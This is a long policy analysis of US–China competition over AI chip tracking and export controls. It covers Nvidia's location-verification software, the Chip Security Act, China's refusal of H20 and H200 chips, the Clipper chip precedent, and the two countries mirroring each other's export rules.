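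The requirement has large gaps. It does not cover universities, manufacturers or other foreign buyers that run their own machines, and the Malaysian shell company in CNAS's smuggling case is unlikely to have disclosed that it was a cloud provider. Owners can also falsify telemetry, which is presumably why Nvidia plans to keep inspecting customers' sites. If a customer refuses, Nvidia's obvious sanction is to stop selling to it, as it did with Megaspeed.

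### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provision, under which the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, that exported advanced chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether they have been diverted. The requirement would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

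A security mechanism can be outside the chip. Timed signals would count, but so would periodic inspections or a certificate from an American company that keeps control of the chips. The Commerce Department chooses among them. Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections give a smuggler time to prepare, and the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case suggest she has a point. If the department chose inspections for every buyer, the Act would change little about how chips work.

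The bill's supporters and opponents read its passage on kill switches very differently. Under that passage, nobody may interpret the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund takes this to forbid kill switches, but the wording does not support that. Officials cannot claim that this Act requires a kill switch, but Congress could still require one later, and Nvidia could still build one.

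The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the bill, points to a clause in the Senate version that orders a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The study would not itself impose a requirement, but it would show foreign buyers that Washington is considering one.

The bill is now likely to pass. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to put it in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. The defence bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the Match Act, on chipmaking equipment. All three measures have already come through the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for final changes, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

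Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans a bill next year that would go further by requiring licences to operate advanced chips. Each chip would check its licence before it connects. This system could stop a chip, while the Chip Security Act, as Infobae notes, would only reveal where a diverted chip was. Foster has not yet published a text, so it is unclear who would issue the licences or whether they would apply to chips inside the United States.

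### The arguments for and against

Supporters usually cite smuggling first, but their argument about trade is better. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without a way to check on chips, Washington must either refuse sales to places like Malaysia, which pushes them towards Chinese suppliers, or sell freely and accept that some chips will reach China. With reliable checks, it could sell more.

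That works only if buyers who accept checks get easier access in return, and so far they have faced both the checks and the restrictions. The Bureau imposed licence requirements on Malaysia and Singapore two weeks before Nvidia announced compulsory tracking there, and neither the Bureau nor Nvidia has promised quicker approval to customers who install the software. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence "if this can help us get approved".

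The trade association for the American chip industry, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection looks weaker now. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately that the company could comply, though they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia now presents its own software as a way of verifying location. Supporters overstate the precision when they promise to locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). By the formula for timed signals, that requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, so the landmark server would have to be very close to the chip.

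The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's main concern is that attackers could break into the location system. Nvidia sells the same chips to American hospitals, power companies and the military, so an intruder could find out where those machines are or, in the worst case, disable them. The Center cites the Clipper chip, which officials had said was secure before an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in its government access feature in 1994.

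The comparison with Clipper is weaker for location checks than for operating licences. Unlike Clipper, a timed reply exposes no customer data, and it cannot stop the chip. An attacker who took over the licensing system that Foster seems to have in mind could shut down data centres. But any new firmware can contain mistakes, and one in Nvidia's would affect a large share of the world's AI computing power.

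The Center also argues, correctly, that location alone reveals little, since a server in Singapore might belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company. The November rule is meant to fill this gap with customer records, but those records are reliable only if the data centre keeps them honestly.

The objection most relevant to a split in the world's AI hardware is that foreign buyers will go elsewhere. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the bill with a 1998 law he voted for, which put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

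The satellite case is a precedent for buyers designing around American law, but the 1998 law restricted sales, and the bill's supporters offer location checks as an alternative to restrictions. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence because they come from a market where Washington already limited what Nvidia could sell and no location check was in force. They show how buyers react to blocked sales, and the reaction to monitored sales could be milder.

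### Access or reporting

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who holds the information | What Washington can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| January rule on chips for China | Law | The buyer and seller, who give it to the Bureau | Refuse the sale |
| November rule on data centres | Law (interim) | The data centre and its supplier | Refuse the sale, or a new use after it |
| November rule on five countries | Law (interim) | The supplier, which reports monthly on American-owned buyers | Refuse sales to other buyers |
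| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia policy | The chip's owner and Nvidia | Audit |
| Chip Security Act | Bill | Companies, which report suspected diversion | Investigate |
| Foster's operating licence | Planned bill | Undecided | Possibly stop the chip |

Most of this is reporting by companies, but the November rule on data centres is already government access, because it gives a state a legally required way to permit or refuse the use of a chip after its sale. However, Washington learns of a forbidden use only if the operator, the supplier or an informant reveals it, and it can then punish the operator but not stop the chips from running. Fleet Intelligence can observe the chips, but no law requires it. If the Chip Security Act passes, the Commerce Department could combine legal force with observation by accepting this kind of software as a security mechanism.

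Supporters of the Act emphasize that location data would stay with companies, which would report only credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A foreign buyer has reason to discount that assurance, because the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in 2025 without any new statute.

Regular reporting to Washington is not yet a normal condition of owning an advanced chip. A German carmaker with its own H200s and no Chinese customers, for example, owes no such reports. The strictest duties fall on data centres that serve Chinese companies and on buyers in the five countries. How foreign data centres respond to the deadline of 17 February 2027 will show how much practical force those duties have. A data centre that applies for a licence by then accepts Washington's right to approve its customers. One that drops its Chinese customers complies without accepting that right,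 and one that hides them is betting that nobody can check.

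## Why a buyer refuses chips it cannot check: China and Nvidia

A government that objects to Washington's conditions can keep American chips out of its country. China has been doing this to Nvidia since the summer of 2025, partly by order and partly by withholding import permission, while pushing its companies towards Chinese chips. Refusing and replacing the chips is the bluntest way to respond in kind, because the refusing state needs no access technology of its own, though it does need other chips.

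Beijing's first public reason for refusing Nvidia's chips was that Americans might be able to track them and switch them off. The worry is technically sound, because no buyer could rule this out, but that doesn't show how far it drove Chinese policy.

### What a buyer cannot rule out

Attestation can show a buyer that a chip is a genuine Nvidia product running approved firmware, but not that the chip lacks undisclosed functions. Testing can't rule them out either, because a hidden function can stay inactive until the chip receives a particular secret value. If that value is 128 bits long, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and a tester trying a billion per second would need roughly 10²² years to try them all.

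The buyer could instead take chips apart and examine the circuits, but a hidden function could be tiny. The security block that Ansari describes would use less than one two-millionth of an H100's transistors. Without Nvidia's own plans, the examiner has nothing to compare the circuits with. Taking a chip apart also destroys it, so the buyer can only test samples. If someone had altered one chip in every hundred, a buyer who destroyed 100 chips would still have about a 37% chance of missing every altered one.

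A buyer that cannot check a chip has to rely on the seller's word. Nvidia has a strong commercial motive to keep its chips free of backdoors and may well be sincere. But its promise doesn't bind the US government, which can pass a new law after the sale or order the company to do something it is forbidden to disclose. A Chinese buyer could hardly win damages from Nvidia in an American court for obeying American law.

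A chip that has no hidden functions on delivery may also gain them later, because Nvidia can sign new firmware at any time. Refusing every update is a poor defence, since updates fix security holes that hackers already know about. Disconnecting the chips from the internet works better, because remote commands cannot reach them and they cannot send information out. But a company that sells AI services online cannot easily isolate its machines, and isolation does not stop a function that runs on a timer, such as an operating licence that expires.

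This argument is too broad, because it applies to almost every chip. Chinese companies cannot fully check American laptop processors, yet they bought them for decades. They cannot fully check Huawei's chips either, though their own government has authority over Huawei. So a buyer who cannot check a chip will not necessarily refuse it. Refusal makes sense if the buyer can also get chips elsewhere, has reason to think the seller's government would use a hidden function, and would lose a lot if that happened.

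### Surveillance and chokepoints

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains in general terms why a government might expect the worst. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

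Nvidia is also a hub, accounting for well over half of the AI computing power that the large chip designers ship. Telemetry and location checks would give Washington the surveillance effect, because they would show who has chips, where, and roughly what they use them for. A kill switch or a refusal to renew operating licences would give it the chokepoint effect.

Washington can already refuse export licences, but a ban stops only new deliveries. A company that has bought 10,000 chips can keep using them for years, and one that expects a ban can stock up. A kill switch could also disable installed chips, so a stockpile would give no protection, and the buyers with the most chips would have the most to lose. A buyer that tolerates export licensing might therefore still refuse chips with built-in controls.

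The two effects also conflict. Surveillance is useful only while buyers stay in the network, and a government that shows it is ready to use the chokepoint gives them a reason to leave.

### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the American export limits of late 2023. The US government banned its sale to China in April 2025 but reversed the ban in July. Nvidia expected strong demand and ordered another 300,000. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on its social media account that foreign manufacturers might have planted backdoors in chips and could use these to operate devices remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems, and that others check device logs and watch for abnormal traffic.

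Ten days later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors". Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, a reference to the Chip Security Act, introduced two months earlier. It also said that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The White House's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, had also recommended exploring location checks.

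The regulator's claims about the lawmakers were better supported than its claims about the technology. Timed location checks needed only ordinary engineering, but disabling a chip despite a determined owner's resistance would have required new hardware. The Jakarta Post's *China flags concerns over potential security risks in Nvidia's H20 chips* (2025) noted that the regulator's statement did not describe any actual flaw in the H20.

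The main threat to Nvidia was a formal security review, because a summons is not a penalty under Chinese law and the fines that could follow were trivial for the company, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). In 2023 the same regulator reviewed the American memory maker Micron and failed it in just over seven weeks, barring operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products. According to Geopolitechs, companies that the ruling did not cover also became wary of Micron. Micron later decided to leave the Chinese market for server chips.

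Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. A spokesperson quoted by Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, said the chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". In August the company went further and opposed kill switches of any kind. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. The post defends monitoring software that is optional and used with the customer's knowledge and consent.

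Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked Nvidia for "relevant proof materials", which the denial does not provide, even if it is true. Nvidia could hand over documents and open its code to inspection, but nobody can prove that a chip has no hidden function. Because no company can strictly meet the demand, the regulator can decide whether it is satisfied according to what policy requires.

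Nvidia's position that such software was optional lasted about 16 months, until it required some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking tool. The tool is not a kill switch, and Nvidia has not broken its promise about kill switches. But the new requirement supports the buyer's argument, because Nvidia shifted its policy under pressure from Washington with no change to the chips.

### From advice to import permits

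In the weeks after the summons, Chinese officials sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20, though Beijing never announced a general ban on Nvidia. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that officials were firmest about government or national security work. By the autumn, Nvidia put its share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero, down from 95% in 2022.

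The next step covered all foreign chipmakers. The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025) describes guidance that new data centres with any state money must use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects one by one. Most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, so the guidance could have a wide effect. But the report relies on two anonymous sources, who did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide and did not name the agency behind it. At least one project, in a north-western province, stopped before construction began.

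In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. Each chip would travel from the factory in Taiwan to the United States for inspection before going on to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The stop is meant to reassure Washington, but a buyer worried about tampering would see it as a chance for American officials to handle every chip.

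Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, nearly three times what it had in stock, at around $27,000 each. But in January, customs officials told import agents that the H200 was not permitted, and other officials told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. Business Day's *China blocks Nvidia’s H200 AI chips despite US export approval* (2026) reports that the authorities gave no reasons, and that some analysts saw the restrictions as a bargaining move ahead of a planned Trump visit to Beijing.

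China eased the block slightly over the summer. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models, but Beijing wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference (running trained models). The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August under case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, understands that each company by then had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

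Meanwhile, Beijing was preparing domestic replacements for Nvidia's chips. In May 2026 a state technology-security agency cleared nine types of Chinese AI chip, including models from Huawei and Alibaba, for use in more sensitive sectors. The Edge Singapore's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* then reported a draft plan to spend two trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres, mostly run by state telecoms companies. Local suppliers would provide at least 80% of technology such as AI chips. The plan could still change, and it excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, the firms that most want Nvidia's chips.

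Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) notes that officials had already projected two trillion yuan of investment in January 2025. It also calls the sum small, at about $60 billion a year compared with the roughly $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies expect to spend in 2026.

### Approved, shipped and counted

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of how many chips Washington had approved for China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* gives the totals, which include AMD's MI325X, a rough equivalent of the H200. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia had stopped shipping the licensed chips by then and gave no reason. That month CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported a large stock of H200s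 waiting at the border. These figures look hard to reconcile with IDC's count of all Nvidia chips.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million | H200s and MI325Xs that the makers asked to sell to China, December 2025 to May 2026 | Outlook India |
| 879,000 | Those that Washington approved | Outlook India |
| About 600,000 | H200s stored in Hong Kong in November 2026 | CNA |
| About 10,000 each | H200s that several large internet companies had obtained by then | CNA |
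| $2.4 billion | Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's series, August to October 2026 | CBS News |
| 678,000 | All Nvidia AI chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 | The Standard |

The gap between approvals and deliveries is the easiest to explain, because a sale needs permission from both governments. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Commerce Department officials told Congress in February and April that China had received no H200s, and in July that exports had been "minimal". The committee's records are consistent with these statements. In *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, Mathur found orders from large Chinese buyers marked as approved but "not shipped".

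The sales figure is consistent with limited sales that began in the summer. At $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, roughly a tenth of the number approved. That is more than several companies with 10,000 each would explain, but some of the chips may have gone to smaller buyers, and the sales series also includes the cheaper H20.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong are harder to account for. At the same price, they would cost about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia says it earned from these sales in the quarter, so Nvidia cannot have sold most of them in those three months. They might be Nvidia's own unsold stock, which stood at 700,000 in December 2025, or intermediaries might have bought them elsewhere. CNA's two anonymous sources do not say who owns them, and nobody has publicly reconciled the numbers. If the stock is as large as the sources say, Beijing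 was the main obstacle last autumn.

Hardly any of the 678,000 chips IDC counted can be licensed H200s, given what American officials said about deliveries up to July. The rest must be weaker chips that remained legal to sell, or smuggled ones. IDC did not say which products it counted. It also put Nvidia's share at 55% for all of 2025, according to Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor*, whereas Nvidia claims a share of zero. The figures differ partly because Nvidia could sell the H20 freely until April that year. Nvidia may also count only its own sales, while IDC may include chips that others brought into China.

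Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from the first half of 2025, or by about 530,000 chips. Huawei's rose by no more than 270,000, so it replaced at most about half of what Nvidia lost. Together, Huawei and the next four Chinese makers, including Alibaba's chip unit (7%) and Cambricon (5%), accounted for at least 47% of the chips shipped. The Chinese share of computing power is lower, because a Huawei chip is less powerful than an H200, and so is the Chinese share of spending. In a June survey by Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*, Chinese technology executives put 30% of their AI chip budgets into local products and expected to reach 46% within a year.

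### How much the tracking proposals mattered

China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before any bill about tracking chips. Its industrial plan Made in China 2025, published in 2015, aimed to replace imported chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy restricts foreign firms' access to the market as Chinese firms catch up. This fairly describes what has happened to Nvidia. The two-trillion-yuan investment projection predates the Chip Security Act by four months, but Trivium traces only the total back that far, so the 80% local share may be newer.

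American export controls gave Beijing a second reason to look beyond Nvidia. From 2022 Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and in the spring of 2025 they lost access to the H20 for three months, although Nvidia had designed it to comply with the controls. After these restrictions, a sensible buyer would have wanted a second supplier even with proof that the H20 had no backdoor.

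American officials also made dependence sound like the purpose of the sales. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that selling advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei and other Chinese firms from catching up. Huang had long argued similarly for keeping China's AI industry on American hardware. Phelix Lee, an analyst at Morningstar, told Bloomberg that Huang's arguments had alerted Beijing to the danger of relying on foreign technology. Some of Washington's China hawks thought the plan was hopeless. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025), called the idea of keeping China dependent by selling it the H200 "a delusion".

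China's restrictions only partly followed the security risk, which suggests that fear of hidden functions was not the main motive. The H20 notices were strictest for government work, and the November 2025 guidance covered publicly funded infrastructure, which fits a security concern. Other parts fit industrial policy better. A kill switch would work just as well on a ByteDance server in Malaysia as on one in Beijing, yet the government let companies keep most of their H200s abroad. According to CNA, Chinese companies had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card by October 2026, and Nvidia has the same power to sign firmware for those cards. Beijing may block these orders too.

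The preference for Chinese chips in inference could reflect a wish to help Huawei or a fear of shutdown. Chinese chips compete better at inference than at training, so protecting that market helps Huawei. But inference also runs the services people use every day, so a shutdown there would do immediate harm, whereas a company whose training run stops loses time and money.

In April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that Beijing was withholding permission for H200 sales because officials were "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry", according to The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing for the missing sales, but his industrial explanation matches most of what China did.

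Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would probably be about the same without the tracking bills. But the bills gave China a public reason to refuse even the chips Washington was willing to sell. Export controls could justify building alternatives to chips China couldn't get, but they didn't easily explain why it would turn down the H20 just after Washington had allowed its sale. A bill requiring location checks let the regulator present refusal as protection for Chinese users. It also gave the security agencies a document to cite, when previously they could only warn of what foreign manufacturers might do.

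The proposals may matter more from now on. If the Chip Security Act passes, Beijing will be able to cite an American law that requires exported chips to be trackable, instead of relying on anonymous experts to argue that they can be tracked. Chinese officials have so far been able to tighten or relax the H200 permits as trade talks required. Relaxing them would be harder for a chip with a legally required tracking function, even one that only reports a location.

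### The precedent of the Clipper chip

American companies faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration introduced in 1993, encrypted telephone calls with a key unique to each chip. Two American agencies each held half of every key, and officials with legal authority to wiretap a call could combine the halves. Nvidia cites the chip in its post as proof that built-in access destroys trust.

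The loudest objection to the Clipper chip was about privacy, but technology companies also argued that customers abroad would not buy equipment the US government could unlock when they could get strong encryption from suppliers elsewhere. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T found a flaw that let users defeat the government's access while keeping the encryption, so the chip could not guarantee the access it was designed to provide. The project was dead by 1996.

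Clipper shows what American exporters feared, but it never really tested the companies' prediction, plausible as it was. Few people outside the US government bought the chip, so there were no established foreign sales to lose. The government had also openly announced Clipper's access function, so buyers could decide how much it bothered them, whereas a Chinese buyer of the H20 had to weigh a function that Nvidia said did not exist.

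The bigger difference is that Nvidia's chips are harder to replace. Encryption is mathematics, so a competent software company in any country could write its own. Replacing Nvidia takes factories, memory and packaging that China is still short of, and companies that have to do without its chips are at a disadvantage. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China wanted more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, even though buyers could not check those chips either.

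## How rival powers copy each other's controls

A state can respond to a rival's chip controls by refusing the chips or by copying the controls (mirroring). Mirroring matters a great deal to the claim that AI hardware will split. If only Washington builds government access into its chips, a buyer who objects can turn to Huawei, but if Beijing does the same, every buyer without chips of its own must choose whose access to accept.

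### Why two laws can look alike

Similar rules in rival states do not prove that one copied the other. A state may adopt a control in retaliation, to punish its rival for an earlier control or to get that control removed. It may borrow a legal design that the rival has already shown to work, whether or not the two are in a dispute. Or both states may have separately reached similar answers to the same danger, such as spying through foreign cameras.

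The causes have different consequences. A trade deal can end retaliation, but a borrowed design stays in the statute book for the next quarrel, and a concession on tariffs does nothing to remove a real fear. Some evidence helps to tell them apart:

| Evidence | Retaliation | Borrowed design | Same fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Days or weeks after the rival's move | Often years after | Either state may act first |
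| Wording | Need not match | Unusual numbers or mechanisms recur | Similar aims, different details |
| Stated reasons | The rival's measure | Foreign or international practice | A danger |
| What would end it | The rival backs down | A change in the law itself | The danger passes |

A government's stated reasons can help show whether a control is retaliation. Governments like to present retaliation as a security measure, but it deters only if the target recognises it, so Beijing usually announces it. In June 2026, China restricted exports to ten American entities, and its commerce ministry said at a press conference that it was acting partly "in response to" a US blacklist of Chinese companies (MOFCOM, 2026). When the ministry makes no such link, that is some evidence that the control is not retaliation.

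One rule can also have several causes. A state can borrow the design of a rival's control, keep it ready for years and then use it to retaliate, roughly as China did with rare earths.

### The rare-earth rules of October 2025

Export law normally covers goods leaving a country's own territory. The US foreign direct product rule also covers goods made entirely abroad with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment derives from them. In 2020 Washington widened the rule to stop foreign factories from supplying Huawei, and TSMC, which uses American equipment in Taiwan, stopped making Huawei's chips. The de minimis rule covers foreign goods if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, 25% for most destinations.

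China dominates the refining of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, motors and chipmaking. On 9 October 2025 it announced rules with both mechanisms, which Freshfields' *China intensifies export controls over rare earths and related technologies* describes. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to send certain magnets and semiconductor materials from one foreign country to another if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, compared with the usual American threshold of 25%. For example, a Japanese firm selling a $1,000 magnet assembly to Germany would have needed Beijing's permission if the assembly contained a dollar's worth of Chinese rare earths. A company would also need a licence if the goods had been made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology.

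The timing suggests retaliation. On 29 September the US Commerce Department issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended its export blacklist to any company at least 50% owned by companies already on it. China replied ten days later, on the first working day after a national holiday, with controls that included its own 50% ownership rule (White & Case, *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*). A ministry spokesman cited both the American rule and the risk that buyers would divert the materials (Mayer Brown, *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials*, 2025).

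But officials probably did not design the whole package over a holiday. Its legal basis was China's 2024 export-control regulations, which already allowed the ministry to control foreign-made goods. Geopolitechs' *China's new export control regulations* calls the clause allowing this China's version of the two American rules, except that the ministry "may" require a licence and so has more discretion. In *China's Turn to National Security Lawfare* (2025), Rao, a law professor at Boston University, finds many other borrowings from American export law, including its blacklists and its concept of a "deemed export".

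Rao also explains why a government that wants to retaliate would write a law. When South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system, China shut down supermarkets owned by the Korean company Lotte, disrupting business and frightening foreign investors. With a law, a government can threaten the same harm without causing it immediately. A law is also a more credible threat than a speech, because it costs money to administer and the public expects the government to use it.

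After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in late October 2025, each side suspended its rule for a year. The parts of the Chinese package that covered foreign-made goods had been due to start on 1 December, so they were suspended before anyone had to comply. The American suspension, published in the Federal Register (2025), ran to 9 November 2026, after which the Affiliates Rule would return unless the department extended the pause.

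When that date came, the two governments formalised a short extension of their trade truce (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). China's pause on the October 2025 rules now lasts until 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, 2026, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*), but neither government has repealed any of its controls.

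The swap is good evidence about motive, because a government that needed these rules to protect its security, whether in Washington or Beijing, would be reluctant to trade them away. *Out of Control*, a law journal article on the foreign direct product rule, objects that the United States limited the Affiliates Rule in return for economic rather than security concessions.

China treated the punitive part of an earlier control as negotiable but kept the part that resembles ordinary military export control. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons makers use. Most observers took the ban as a reply to new American chip restrictions. China later suspended the ban, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January. But Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical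 minerals* (2026) quotes the China specialist Bonnie Glaser, who points out that licensing continues and that sales to American military users are still forbidden.

### The draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the proposal would ban exports of AI that writes malicious code to attack critical systems. It would require a licence to export some AI chip designs, the methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster, and the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

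A model counts as advanced if it meets any one of three tests: training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) traces the 10²⁶ figure to a 2023 Biden executive order. The same threshold reappeared in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025.

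That number is the best evidence of borrowing, because it suits Chinese conditions badly. By October 2026 the most heavily trained Chinese models had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the operations test caught none of them, while the parameter test caught four. A regulator starting from Chinese models would probably have written only the parameter test. The ministry told reporters that it had referred to international practice, which is consistent with borrowing.

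There is little sign that the revision was retaliation. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) dates closed-door talks on restricting foreign access to Chinese models to June 2026, months before the American rule on overseas data centres. The ministry described the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. But Beijing has used the same catalogue against the United States before. In 2020, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

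China also has its own reason for controls, because it now has AI technology worth keeping. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed. Companies must now register any transfer of a listed technology to a foreign owner, even though the catalogue of those technologies is still a draft. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such interim registration and thinks Beijing wants the data before deciding what to license.

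The exemptions are wide. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the ministry's full explanation:

- The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers.
- Foreigners may use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, because the model itself stays on the provider's machines.
- Open-source releases, computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, and chip designs sent to foreign factories for manufacture would get near-automatic licences.
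- Products made with the listed technologies fall outside the controls.

The last exemption matters most for AI hardware. The draft restricts the design methods for some AI chips, but under it a Malaysian company that bought finished Ascend chips would not need Beijing's permission, either at the sale or afterwards.

So far the registration duty has not blocked the big open-source developers. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state broadcaster's report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered, released models and licensed them abroad within six days of the announcement. The broadcaster has an obvious interest in showing that the system works smoothly.

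### When Washington was the worried buyer

When Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over the H20, they expressed a fear that American officials have long had about Chinese equipment. In 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that the telecoms makers Huawei and ZTE could not be trusted to be free of foreign state influence, though it published no proof of a backdoor. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most radio and network equipment before sale, stopped authorising new equipment from the two companies.

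Controls on cars followed in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued a rule that bars connected cars with certain Chinese or Russian software from model year 2027, and with certain communications hardware from model year 2030. The rule also bars manufacturers under Chinese control from selling connected cars in the United States, wherever they build them. The department was concerned that a supplier could collect data on drivers and roads or take control of a car remotely. Like China's regulator with the H20, the department acted because of who could access the device and did not need to find a flaw in it.

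China acted first on cars. News agencies reported in March 2021 that the Chinese military had barred Teslas from its sites because of their cameras, nearly three years before Washington opened its investigation of Chinese cars. Nothing in the American rule suggests that its drafters were copying or responding to that ban. Security services worry about any foreign-built car with cameras and a permanent internet connection.

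The timing also complicates Rao's account of China as the imitator. She counts China's cybersecurity reviews, which can bar foreign network products, among the institutions that resemble American ones. But China introduced trial reviews of network products in 2017, two years before the executive order that led to the American process. It then published a draft of new review rules less than two weeks after that order. Each state had reason to fear the other's technology before the other had a law addressing that risk, though borrowing may have shaped the details later.

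Lately the exchange has become open retaliation. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment it considers too risky to authorise. *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), by CISTEC, a Japanese institute that studies trade controls, lists American action since December 2025 against foreign drones, home routers and undersea cables, followed in July 2026 by advanced robots and power inverters. Eight days after the robot announcement, China opened its first national-security investigation into foreign trade. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026), the investigation covers imported printers and copiers whose drivers or embedded software foreigners develop, test or maintain.

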